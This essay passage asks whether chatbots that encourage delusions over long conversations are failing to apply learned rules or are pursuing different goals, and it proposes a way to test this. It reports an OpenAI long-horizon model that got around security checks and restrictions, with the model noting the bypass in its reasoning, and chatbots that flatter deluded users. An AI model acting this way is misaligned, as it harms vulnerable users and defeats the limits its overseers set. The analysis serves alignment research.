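OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such problem that the company caught before a wide release. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone on difficult problems for very long periods got around restrictions in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations,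 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The careful release succeeded, but OpenAI discovered the problem only because the model misbehaved in real use.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, who co-wrote Claude's constitution, disputes in general terms the last step of the pessimistic inference, from imperfect training to catastrophe. Small flaws in an AI's motives would be dangerous if it pursued long-term goals of its own as hard as it could. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. But a chatbot that encourages delusions is already failing to behave as its developers instructed, so the room for error would have to cover failures of this kind.

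### A rule that isn't applied, or a different goal?

An unsafe reply at turn 200 could mean that the model learned the safe behaviour but something in the conversation suppressed it. It could also mean that the model had a different aim all along, and that safe replies happened to serve that aim in training. Only the second explanation would be an example of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

*Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* suggests that ChatGPT might lose access to what it knows when it is "six hours deep in a conversation", or that it might be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction. The piece describes a peculiar mixture of drives as more likely, but acknowledges that this is only speculation.

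The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | If a rule isn't applied | If the model has another goal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the context | Can restore or remove the safe behaviour | Matter mainly when they affect the goal | Rewording one message reversed Grok's reply to Lee |
| Behaviour across conversations | No coordinated effort | Seeks the same outcome by other routes | Yudkowsky and Soares see no such strategy |
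| Training in remembering instructions | Reduces failures | Changes little | OpenAI's long-running model stayed aligned for longer |

The second row comes from a concession in *AI-Induced Psychosis*. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if ChatGPT wanted as much delusional agreement as possible, it might urge a deluded hedge fund manager to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. They note that it does nothing like this, and they see only local behaviour that pushes in a harmful direction. Elsewhere in the supplement, they doubt that it makes sense to speak of mid-2025 models as having preferences at all.

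Brooks's case also suggests that the context contributes to these failures. Gemini helped him break free when he consulted it in a new chat, but it made similar mistakes itself when New York Times journalists tested it. And when Lu and colleagues kept Llama's internal vectors close to its usual assistant character, it gave a much safer reply to the same user messages, so the safe behaviour was apparently still available.

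"Forgetting" is too simple a description of these failures. The small model OLMo 3 7B detected distress in deluded users nearly as often as in others but directed them to help much less often, so it failed to act on information it had. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably say that this is their point, since *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* argues that what matters is the machinery that selects which character a model presents. But unreliable selection is different from a hidden goal, and the evidence from long chats mostly supports unreliable selection. Flattery is the most likely exception, because it can appear from the first message and may reflect a learned tendency to seek approval.

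OpenAI's long-running model is harder to classify. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which suggests the model was losing track of its rules. In one incident, though, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around a security check, so it can't have lost track of that restriction. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI trained the model not to give up, and the model applied this persistence to getting past its limits. If he is right, one trained behaviour carried over too far and overrode another.

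Researchers could test chatbots more directly by copying a conversation just before an unsafe reply. They would let the model continue as usual in one copy, and in the other ask it whether the reply it was about to give could harm the user. If it answered no, the conversation would have changed its judgment as well as its behaviour. If it answered yes but still wrote the unsafe reply in the first copy, it would have the rule but not be applying it. To show that the model had a different goal, researchers would need more evidence, such as the model reaching the same harmful outcome another way after they had blocked the first.
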